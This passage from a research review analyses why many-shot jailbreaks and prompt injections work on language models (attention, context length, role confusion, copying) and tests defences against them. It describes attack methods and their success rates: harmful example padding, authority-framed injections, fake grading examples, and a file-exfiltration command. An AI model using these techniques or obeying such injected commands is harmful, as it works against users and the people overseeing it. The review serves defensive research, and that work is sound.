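In an experiment that removes attention heads, how quickly the attack's success rate rises with more examples matters more than the success rate at any one length. Removing heads might make the model more likely to refuse everything, or damage its writing so badly that no answer counts as harmful. Either would lower the success rate without affecting how the model learns from examples. The experiment would therefore also have to include harmless many-shot tasks and single requests with no examples.

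No published study appears to have ablated induction heads during a many-shot jailbreak. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a method that such a study could follow. It removed the top 1% or 3% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and compared the effect with removing random heads, but only on ordinary tasks.

The closest evidence comes from other jailbreaks. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) examined a single-prompt attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. Removing certain "continuation heads" lowered the attack's success rate on three sets of harmful requests, while removing certain "safety heads" raised it. This shows that individual heads can push a model towards continuing or refusing, but the study did not identify the continuation heads as induction heads.

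If the examples in a many-shot attack drew a growing share of attention as more were added, that would fit the toy model. But measuring attention without removing heads would probably not show that this attention causes the model to comply. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in other text, and found that the wrapping drew about the same amount of attention whether or not the model complied. Removing selected heads entirely reduced compliance, but scaling their output or adjusting their attention had weak and inconsistent effects.

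## Do long contexts weaken refusals without harmful examples?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that replacing harmful examples with harmless text sometimes still helps an attacker. This is unexpected if many-shot jailbreaking works because a model copies compliant answers or infers a task from them. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless ones, a single example repeated many times, or meaningless text. They concluded that context length matters more than content, but their detailed results support only a weaker claim.

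### Length against content

Kim and colleagues tested eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used 50 harmful requests, leaving out any that models answered when asked directly. GPT-4o judged the responses mainly by whether the model had accepted the request, so an attack counted as successful may not have produced usable harmful information.

Each prompt began with an instruction, continued with the filler and ended with the request. In most experiments, the instruction was itself a jailbreak that told the model to drop its safety rules. Attack success then tended to follow a curve with three phases. It peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the context grew, and in some models rose again near the maximum length. These are the rates for six of the models with harmful examples of about 250 tokens each:

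| Model | Jailbreak instruction, no examples | Highest rate with 1 to 4 examples | 256 examples | 512 examples | Ordinary instruction, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 21% | 7% | 87% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 79% | 0% | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 26% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3% | 49% | 4% | 88% | 78% |

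The early peak disappeared when the prompt used an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant. No model in the table complied more than 10% of the time with up to 256 examples, or about 64,000 tokens. The early peak therefore depended on the jailbreak instruction. The later fall may also have depended on it, because that instruction is at the start of the prompt and each added example takes some attention away from it, but nobody has tested this.

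The late rise did not depend on the jailbreak instruction, but it was large in only two of the six models. It also came at the very end of their context windows, and Kim and colleagues did not check whether the models could still do ordinary tasks at that length.

The paper's main evidence that context length matters more than the number of examples comes from varying how long the examples are. In Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when 128 long examples filled the context, compared with 4% for 128 examples a quarter as long. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't fit this pattern. With 128 examples, its attack success rate was 68% at about 8,000 tokens, under 5% at 32,000 and 88% at 128,000.

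Content also made a large difference at the full length, even in the two models with a clear late rise. All these prompts included the same jailbreak instruction:

| Filler, about 128,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 87% | 88% |
| Varied harmless examples | 71% | 33% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 4% | 79% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 8% | 85% |
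| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 76% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% | 95% |
| Essays | 68% | 15% |

The rates in each column vary too much for length alone to have decided the outcome. Longer contexts also did not always help the attacker. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, adding essays first raised the success rate from 16% to 49%, but adding more lowered it to below 1%.

Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from mixing topics, whereas Anil and colleagues had found that variety helps when the examples don't cover the request's topic. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference. Theirs came from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training, while the earlier study generated new ones. The topic of the examples still affected the success rate in some models. At the full length, the rate against Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 43% with examples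 about discrimination to 100% with examples about crime.

Safety training may also explain why harmless examples sometimes worked better than harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples before instruction tuning, as the copying account predicts, but more vulnerable to harmless ones afterwards. Llama 3.1's developers had trained it to resist many-shot jailbreaking, so the harmful examples may have prompted it to refuse. In the tuned model, the loss on harmful answers kept falling with more examples even though the attack almost never succeeded. A power law in loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will eventually comply.

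*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that harmless text can weaken refusals, because its prompts contained neither a jailbreak instruction nor example answers. On 80 harmful requests, adding long harmless text raised the attack success rate from 24% to 59% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 24% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 23% to 29% in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models already answered some of these requests without the added text, so part of the rise may come from borderline cases. Text on the same topic as the request had much more effect than irrelevant text, and the position of the request also mattered, so length was again only part of the cause.

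### Lost safety or lost ability?

Mistral-7B refused less often as Shah and colleagues added text, but its attack success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%. The model was apparently accepting more requests while becoming less able to carry them out. Researchers can't separate these two changes using the refusal rate alone, so they also need to measure what the model can still do.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, did this with AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model uses simulated tools to carry out harmful tasks or harmless counterparts. To keep the tasks easy, they used versions with step-by-step instructions. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, or less if a model couldn't accept that much. With random tokens placed after the task, the four models changed in different ways:

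| Model | Refusal rate on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then rose near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

How far Grok's refusal rate fell is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes a drop by half.

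Grok's falling refusal rate isn't clear evidence of a loss of safety, because the model could no longer complete harmless tasks and its score on harmful tasks also fell to zero. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its performance on harmless tasks halved, so the rise isn't clear evidence of a gain in safety either. DeepSeek comes closest to a real loss of safety. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its refusals dipped and its score on harmful tasks rose, while its general ability mostly held up.

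Random tokens are also an unusual kind of context. GPT-4.1-nano performed better when the padding was fiction or Wikipedia articles, and both its performance and Grok's fell more slowly when the padding came before the task. Some refusals came only after a model had begun using its tools, especially in Grok with long padding. These count as refusals even though the model may already have completed part of a harmful task.

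Refusals can increase even when there is nothing harmful to refuse. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models up to 512,000 tokens about an invented world and asked questions with a false premise. The right response was to correct the premise. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer at 2,000 tokens, but declined 90% of the questions at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15% at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. A rising refusal rate in a long context may therefore mean only that the model can't find or use the information it needs.

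### Dilution

Neutral filler barely affected fact retrieval in most of the small models Liu tested, but refusal may be more fragile. To refuse, a model has to attend to the harmful part of a request, and perhaps also to a safety instruction much earlier in the context. Filler could draw attention away from either.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, placed up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between a safety instruction and a jailbreak prompt. As the gap grew, the instruction helped Qwen3.5-4B less, and eventually the model resisted less often with the instruction than without it. Other safeguards, which changed the model's weights or activations at every token position, remained effective. This fits dilution, because the model doesn't have to retrieve those safeguards from its context. But dilution doesn't explain why the instruction became harmful, since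 an instruction that receives almost no attention should have almost no effect.

The harmless filler also affected the model when there was no safety instruction. The model resisted the jailbreak 45% of the time without filler, slightly more often (53%) with 8,192 tokens of it, and clearly less often (36%) with 65,536, the largest amount. Lowet and Kurzeja ran this test with one family of jailbreaks. They left out three others because filler strongly changed their results even in the undefended model.

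Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated dilution from length more directly. They studied 15 safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe instead of responding to it. In one condition, they surrounded a harmful passage with harmless Wikipedia text. In the other, they repeated the harmful passage until it filled the same space. The classifiers detected this share of the harmful inputs:

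| Filler | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85% | 68% |

Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, though some remained even without harmless text. In the six classifiers that Chen and colleagues examined internally, harmless text cut the harmful passage's share of attention to between a fifth and a third of its original level. Hiding the harmless text raised these classifiers' average detection rate from 48% to 70%. Amplifying attention to the passage in selected heads raised detection by at most 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same in random heads slightly lowered it. Attention to the passage affects detection, but these heads account for only a small part of the loss. A chat model's refusals may also depend on other mechanisms.

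*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) proposes a similar effect in reasoning models, where long harmless reasoning weakens the internal signal that leads to refusal. Dilution could also explain why on-topic text was more effective for Shah and colleagues, since a model probably attends to it more than to irrelevant text. Dilution does not explain the late jump in Kim and colleagues' results as well. Doubling the filler from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens should at most halve the request's share of attention, yet compliance in Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4% to 78% under the ordinary instruction. For dilution to explain that rise, a small change in attention would have to push the model over a sharp threshold.

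### Scarce safety training on long inputs

Models may refuse less reliably in long contexts because developers mostly use short requests to train refusals. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary long-context tasks mixed with either short safety examples or ones averaging 40,900 tokens. The long examples improved safety more on a test with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

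Huang and colleagues also tested a short version of their own data, with the long context removed and the questions and answers kept. It again helped less than the full version, so better questions alone don't explain the difference. However, removing the context also removed the harmful material that some tasks asked the model to recognise. Five of the test's ten tasks also appeared in the training data, and the test used multiple-choice questions instead of free responses.

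A separate benchmark, also called *LongSafety* (2025), found that most of the 16 models tested gave safe responses less than 55% of the time on long-context tasks. Safety on short inputs did not reliably predict safety on long ones. Scarce training could explain this mismatch and why models from different developers change in opposite directions. It is a less specific explanation than dilution, though, because it doesn't predict which kinds of filler will reduce safety the most.

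### Copying the habit of answering

Harmless examples still show an assistant answering every question. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up this general tendency to respond. If so, copying could explain the effect of harmless examples too, but it can't explain the effects of essays or meaningless prose, which contain no answers to copy.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested the idea by mixing harmless and harmful examples before 1,404 harmful requests. They held the number of harmful examples $N_h$ at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones $N_b$, and fitted the probability of compliance $P$ with

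$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1).$$

In Gemma-4-31B ($\beta_2$ = −0.20) and Llama-3.1-8B ($\beta_2$ = −0.18), 31 harmless examples roughly halved the odds of compliance. If every answered question taught the model to comply, $\beta_2$ would be positive instead. The effect was indistinguishable from zero in OLMo-3.1-32B. Only GPT-OSS-20B had a positive value, 0.03, which would raise the odds by about 12%.

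These results are also evidence against length as a general cause of weaker refusals, because each harmless example lengthened the context. They fit the Bayesian account better. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B, where eight harmless examples raised attack success from 2% to 22%, but their prompts also contained the jailbreak instruction.

The habit of answering seems to carry over to harmful requests at one stage of training. Dai and Patel tested earlier versions of OLMo and found that harmless examples made the models comply with harmful requests more often after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The effect disappeared after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

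## Is prompt injection a competition for attention?

Unlike a jailbreak, which succeeds when a model fails to refuse, a prompt injection can succeed with a command the model would carry out for its user, such as sending an email. The model's mistake is following that command when it comes from a document instead of the user.

One explanation is interference. Before it answers, the model has to find the text that sets its task. The user's request matches that cue, but so may a command in the document, much as "cabinets" can stand in for "key" as the subject of "are". If a head gives the trusted instruction a score of $s_T$ and the injected one a score of $s_I$, the softmax divides its attention between them in the ratio

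$$\frac{a_I}{a_T} = e^{s_I - s_T}.$$

An injected command that scores as high as the user's request gets as much attention, and one that scores one point lower gets about 37% as much.

Researchers have measured attention moving from the trusted instruction to the injected one. These measurements show where heads attend, but they don't establish that a head picks out the injected text because it looks like an instruction, so calling that resemblance a cue is still an analogy.

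### Attention Tracker

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) examined attention from the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer. When the data contained an injection, certain heads in Llama-3-8B attended much less to the trusted instruction and more to the injected command. The kinds of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the trusted instruction.

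To build a detector from this effect, they generated 30 random sentences and made an attack version of each by adding a simple command to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head if its attention to the trusted instruction satisfied

$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the clean or attacked sentences. With $k$ at 4, about 0.3% of Llama's heads passed, or roughly three out of 1,024. The detector averages these heads' attention to the trusted instruction and flags an input when the average is low.

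Hung and colleagues report the detector's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean input. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two public datasets and five models of up to nine billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.97 to 1.00. Using all of Llama's heads lowered it from 0.99 to 0.82 on one dataset, so most of the useful signal comes from a few heads.

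The chosen heads were selected for losing attention on the 30 sentences, but the selection rule doesn't guarantee that they do so on other data, so their success there is a real finding. That success doesn't show that the shift in attention causes the model to follow the injected command. The shift might instead result from the model's early layers having already selected the injected task.

### Long tool outputs

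*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the detector on banking and workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the data an agent retrieves with its tools. The average AUROC was only 0.57. On two other benchmarks with tool-using assistants, the detector scored 0.72 and 0.89, so it does not fail on all such tasks.

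Length may be part of the problem. Kawasaki and Lee note that the detector's public code computes a ratio for each head:

$$\text{focus} = \frac{A_{\text{instruction}}}{A_{\text{instruction}} + A_{\text{data}}}$$

Here $A$ is the total attention to each part of the input. Suppose the trusted instruction and an injected command are each one token with an attention score of 8, and each token of harmless data scores 0. With 1,000 harmless tokens, the injection lowers the focus from 0.75 to 0.43. With 20,000, it lowers the focus only from 0.13 to 0.11, because the harmless data already receives most of the attention. Hung and colleagues found that data length barely affected the focus, but they tested much shorter inputs.

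A test on long documents fits this explanation. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector on papers, résumés, emails and code that ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The detector missed at most 21% of the attacks on each type of document, but wrongly flagged 23% to 43% of the clean documents.

Length can't explain everything, though. Kawasaki and Lee found that 42% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B attended more to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo input contained an attack. The detector excludes these heads by design. A classifier that could use them reached an average AUROC of 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, while the original method reached 0.62 with the same training data. These figures come from only 51 samples.

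### Presence or obedience?

A detector can respond to whether an injection is present or to whether the model follows it. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey separated the two in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They gave Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B 2,000 attacks each and used a language model to judge whether each response had followed the injected command. They then compared the attacks that were followed and those that weren't with the same 1,000 clean inputs.

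They tested five internal signals. One was Attention Tracker. Two were classifiers that read the model's vector just before it answers, one trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones and the other to recognise when an agent has just received an injection from a tool. Another looked for attack-related concepts, such as "fraud", in the model's internal vectors. The last measured how much the untrusted text resembled a system message, the developer's instructions, in the model's internal representation. These are the AUROCs:

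| Signal | Qwen, attack obeyed | Qwen, attack not obeyed | Gemma, attack obeyed | Gemma, attack not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Injection received from a tool | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Resemblance to a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Clean or injected prompt | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

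Attention Tracker was best at detecting attacks that the model followed, but it missed many that the model did not follow. Across all attacks, its AUROC was 0.794 in Qwen and 0.707 in Gemma, well below the original scores. The classifier for clean and injected prompts showed the opposite pattern. Attention seems to reflect whether the model is using the injected text. A model may register an obvious attack strongly and, for that reason, not follow it.

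The attacks that succeeded may also have differed in wording from those that failed. To make more attacks succeed, Gupta and Tembey added a sentence to some of them telling the model to carry out the embedded command, and this sentence could itself draw attention. It appeared in 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks but only 53 of Qwen's 800. Since Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large in Qwen, the added sentence probably doesn't explain that advantage.

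Researchers can show that attention affects obedience only by changing the attention. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a defence that learns how much each head should attend to untrusted text, and the defended models obeyed far fewer injections. The defence made most heads attend less to untrusted text, but it made some attend more. With only the increases applied, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 28% of injections in a set of emails, up from 11%, and obeyed 0.3%, down from 0.9%. Attention to an injection can evidently help a model recognise it, so the effect of that attention depends on which heads are attending.

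### Attention to a warning

If trusted and injected instructions compete, a warning that attracts more attention might protect better. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, examined this in automatic grading, where a student adds text to an answer to get a higher mark. In Qwen3-4B, the added text received more attention than the marking criteria, and attention to the criteria fell by about 0.001 per sentence, from a normal range of 0.005 to 0.015.

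They then compared three warnings:

| Warning | Attention to the warning | Attention to the injected text | Reduction from no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer: treat what follows as data | 0.073 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| After the answer: check for hostile content | 0.071 | 0.0151 | about 28% |
| After the answer: limits on the final mark | about 0.090 | 0.0143 | about 32% |

The warning that received the most attention did not reduce attention to the injected text the most. Li and colleagues attribute the largest reduction to the position and wording of the warning placed before the answer. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so only a warning before the answer can change how the model represents the injected text.

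This is a small case study of one model. It averages attention over all heads, which can hide the few that matter, and this comparison measures protection by attention to the injected text rather than by the marks. It is still evidence against the simplest version of the competition account, in which a warning works only by taking attention away from the attack.

### Repeated tool calls

The attention account doesn't require copying, but one analysis explicitly invokes induction heads. *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use*, from the security vendor Zenity Labs, examines Qwen3-1.7B. In its main example, the model has already made a legitimate tool call, and the tool's output contains a command to make another. The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features contribute to the next token, and traced the second call partly to the marker that opened the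 first one.

Because the same two tokens came before both markers, Zenity Labs suggested that the model might be repeating a pattern, as an induction head would, instead of following the injected command.

The researchers noted that all 544 prompts in their dataset had the same structure, so induction should have encouraged a second call in every one, yet many of the attacks failed. Success depended on the wording of the command and the format of the tool's output. When they put the output in a separate role in the conversation, attacks succeeded much less often. In one later example, adding a "title" field to the output stopped the attack. They concluded only that repetition was "possibly due to induction".

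Induction also explains at most part of the behaviour. It could make the model more likely to open a tool call, but the model has to get the attacker's choice of tool from the injected text. The researchers didn't identify or remove any induction heads. They also found that many of the important features had no clear meaning and that their graphs left out much of the computation.

The main objection to a copying account is that one short injection can succeed without repetition and without giving the model an earlier example of obedience to copy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a single plain command in a paper made Llama-3.1-8B rate the paper 8 or 9 out of 9 every time, compared with 3% of the time without the command. A message written as if it came from someone in authority succeeded against GPT-5.6 61% of the time, averaged over four tasks, compared with 8% with no attack.

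Repetition can still make an injection more effective. Li and colleagues also tried an attack that added 32 invented examples in which a grader gave full marks regardless of quality. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, this attack raised the mark for 20% to 72% of answers, depending on the dataset, while injected instructions without such examples raised it for under 10%. The attack resembles many-shot jailbreaking, and in both cases it is unclear whether the model copies the examples or infers a more lenient standard from them.

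### Misjudging the speaker

A model might also obey an injection because it represents the command as coming from the user. In chat systems, markers around each part of the context show whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models identify the source of text by these markers or by how the text sounds.

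Researchers took neutral web text, wrapped the same passages in the markers for each role, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the text was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to real conversations, where the style of a message affected the result more than its markers did. When they put users' messages inside tool markers, the classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88% in four models, and the tool role at most 20%.

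This measure also predicted which attacks would succeed. The researchers placed the same command, to send a private file to an outside server, in 212 framings, some of which attributed the text to the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The relationship held even among framings that all attributed the text to the user.

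A framing could make a command more persuasive and also make it look more like user text, so the correlation doesn't prove that the misjudged role causes obedience. A separate experiment by Ye and colleagues gives stronger evidence about style. They wrote an argument for complying with a harmful request that imitated the model's own reasoning, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Rewriting the same argument in a different style cut this to 10%, whereas replacing the argument with an absurd one made little difference. The attack's success apparently depended much more on its style than on its logic.

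This account is compatible with competition for attention. If a model represents an injected command as user text, that feature can become part of the command's keys, and heads that attend to the user's request will then score the command higher. Attention may also affect whether the model represents the command as user text. When Shilov and colleagues changed how heads attended to untrusted text, the classifier rated injected commands as less like user text.

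Researchers could separate the effect of attention from that of the misjudged role by changing the model's representation of who is speaking while holding its attention pattern fixed. If the model then stopped obeying the injected instruction, the misjudged role must act at least partly through something other than attention.

### Harmless text around an injection

Neither account clearly predicts that a longer document will make an injection more effective. In the softmax ratio at the start of this section, the scores of other tokens cancel out, so neutral filler reduces attention to the user's request and to the injected command by the same proportion. Filler could still affect the injection's success if it changes the relative positions of the request and the command, or if it weakens a safeguard that has to detect the injection within the surrounding text.

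The evidence so far is mainly about defences. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to resist injections followed at most 1% of the attacks on three benchmarks with short inputs, but 78% on the long documents in *LongPIBench*. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. When Liu and colleagues varied the amount of harmless text, undefended models were vulnerable at every length, while defences weakened as the text grew. They suggest dilution and position as possible causes but didn't test either explanation, although injections in the middle or at the end of a document worked better than those at the start.

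*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) used 694 pairs of short and long contexts with the same questions and answers. The long versions averaged about 4,000 words, and existing defences lost accuracy or security on them. But a language model had written the extra text on the same topic as the original, so the long versions also contained more relevant distractors.

On undefended models, the strongest simple attacks succeed too often for these tests to show much further gain from extra text. Llama-3.1-8B, the default model in *LongPIBench*, already followed 94% to 100% of them. A better test would start with an injection that succeeds about half the time, then add neutral text while keeping the injection the same distance from the end of the input.

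## Which defences follow from these mechanisms, and how well do they work?

Developers can defend a model by changing what enters its context, how they train it, what they add to the prompt, or how its attention heads process the context. Any of these changes can also weaken ordinary in-context learning, because many-shot attacks and useful examples probably rely on the same heads. Anil and colleagues warned that this overlap could make the attack hard to stop without harming in-context learning. Most tests of defences measure general ability, but few measure whether the model can still learn a new task from examples.

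### Controlling what enters the context

A short context cannot hold hundreds of examples. In the longest attacks that Anil and colleagues used to request harmful help from Claude 2.0, 205 examples took up nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens each. Attacks with eight examples succeeded at most 1.2% of the time, so a limit of about 2,700 tokens would have blocked nearly all of these attacks. It would also have ruled out long documents and harmless tasks that take many examples to learn. It would not have stopped the attacks that made the model insult users, because those needed only about eight examples.

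Removing distractors does less damage than a strict length limit, but it has to be thorough because Gao and colleagues found that even a small share of hard distractors can cause most of the performance loss. Removal works best when ordinary software can track the current facts and give the model only the final state instead of a long log of changes. A filter that removes text because it resembles other text would be risky, since it could remove the examples in a few-shot prompt, which resemble each other by design.

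Plain many-shot attacks are easy to spot because they are full of harmful text. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that an input classifier, a separate model that screens prompts, stopped all of them. The researchers then got past the classifier with a modified attack, so screening may not stop attackers who adapt. Harmless padding could also hide an attack, as it often hid harmful passages from the classifiers in *LongGuard*. Screening should do little harm to the model's ability to learn from examples, because it leaves accepted prompts unchanged.

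A developer can also strip the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, which forces an attacker to invent labels for the speakers. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 48 examples. On three sets of harmful requests, stripping the markers cut the rate of inappropriate answers from 22–45% to at most 1%. When the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, the rate fell only from 97% to 64%. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model had trouble interpreting the invented labels, so a more capable model, such as Claude 2.0, might gain less protection.

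### Training against the attack

Training could raise the number of examples an attack needs, or it could stop extra examples from helping at all. The power law for the loss on a harmful answer separates these two effects. If the floor $K$ is zero, taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line:

$$\log L(n) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

The intercept, $\log C$, is the height of the line at one example, and the exponent $\alpha$ is its steepness. Suppose that an attack succeeds once the loss falls to some level $L^*$. The number of examples it needs is then

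$$n^* = \left(\frac{C}{L^*}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of examples an attack needs by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 if $\alpha$ is 1/2 and 16 if $\alpha$ is 1/4. If adding another jailbreak halves $C$, the attack needs only a quarter or a sixteenth as many examples. To stop attacks however long they are, training has to bring the exponent down to zero or raise the floor above $L^*$.

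The exponents for harmful requests are small. If the floor is zero, a loss that falls by a third between 1 and 64 examples has an exponent of about 0.1. At that exponent, raising $C$ by 10% multiplies the number of examples needed to reach the same loss by about 2.6. A higher $C$ may therefore be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge, but a slightly better attack can cancel the gain.

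Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a separate model rates highly, had the same effect. Fine-tuning a model to give harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples also raised the intercept and barely changed the exponent when the model was tested with up to 30 examples. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of attack gave a similar result in a smaller version of Claude 2.0. The floor did not change significantly either.

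After fine-tuning on the attack, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely, but adding harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely. Anil and colleagues think the model had already learned what the harmless answers looked like, so more examples of them didn't help. If so, the result doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to learn new tasks in context. The experiment did not test that ability.

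Ackerman and Panickssery used fine-tuning to largely stop additional examples in an attack from making harmful answers more likely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts, which included attacks followed by an appropriate reply, ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. Half of the attacks used invented speaker labels. At the largest number of examples tested, the fine-tuned model gave inappropriate answers at most 4% of the time on each of four datasets, compared with 22% to 97% before fine-tuning. The loss on inappropriate answers no longer fell with more examples on three datasets, but on the fourth it still fell by about 2.5% with each doubling of the number of examples.

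They attribute this success to the invented labels in their training data, because without them the model resisted only attacks like those it had trained on. Attack length may also explain the different results. Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as the ones they trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples and tested no more than 48. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that their model would start to fail on the fourth dataset at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They call this four times the model's context window, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length is possible.

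The fine-tuned model learned from harmless examples as well as the original model did in the one task that tested this directly. The prompt had no instructions and contained up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each paired with a string of the words "odds" and "evens". This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since the training data had also included artificial number tasks. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. But in long harmless conversations, two AI judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's.

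Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering, with vectors meant to help the model distinguish the user's text from its own. The vectors either had too little effect on the attack or disrupted ordinary in-context processing as well. We would expect this trade-off if the attack and ordinary in-context learning share the same mechanisms, but poorly chosen vectors could also produce it.

### Adding warnings and refusals

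Developers can also defend against the attack by adding text to the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Anil and colleagues' 205-example attack succeeded 61% of the time against Claude 2.0. Placing 20 refused requests before the attack lowered this only to 54%, while placing a warning before the attack and a similar one after the final question lowered it to 2%. Anil and colleagues left the warnings' effect on harmless prompts to future work.

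The harmful examples outnumbered the refusals by ten to one, so the weak effect of the refusals fits the idea that models add up evidence from examples. The warnings may have worked better because of their content, or because one of them came just before the answer.

Position matters a great deal for SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues built on their theory of implicit fine-tuning. SafeEnd adds one fixed exchange after the user's request, in which an assistant refuses a different harmful request. These are the results for HarmBench attacks with 32 examples, and for harmless requests from a test of excessive caution called XSTest:

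| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeEnd | Harmless requests refused, no defence | Harmless requests refused, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 19.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | not reported | not reported |

SafeEnd did not weaken in tests with up to 256 examples. Across seven tests of general ability and long-document reading, no model's score fell by more than 0.7 points. By comparison, a fine-tuning defence called MUSE left attack success at 25% in Llama and raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests to 28%. The attack succeeded 58% of the time when the researchers moved SafeEnd's exchange to the start of Llama's context, and 42.5% of the time when they moved it to the middle.

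The size of the improvement in the small models is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for the undefended versions, and Kim and colleagues found much lower success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd as a corrective training step that moves the harmful request's activations back towards refusal. This explanation can't be right as stated, because text added after the request can affect only later positions, including the one where the answer begins. The model might instead be copying the recent refusal, though not every time, since it still answers most harmless questions followed by the same exchange.

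Chen and colleagues left most tests against adaptive attackers for future work, even though the exchange is fixed and printed in full in the paper. They also did not test whether a model can still learn an unfamiliar task from many examples. A refusal on another topic interrupts the pattern of the examples just before the answer, so it could impair in-context learning more than the general scores indicate.

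### Gating attention to untrusted text

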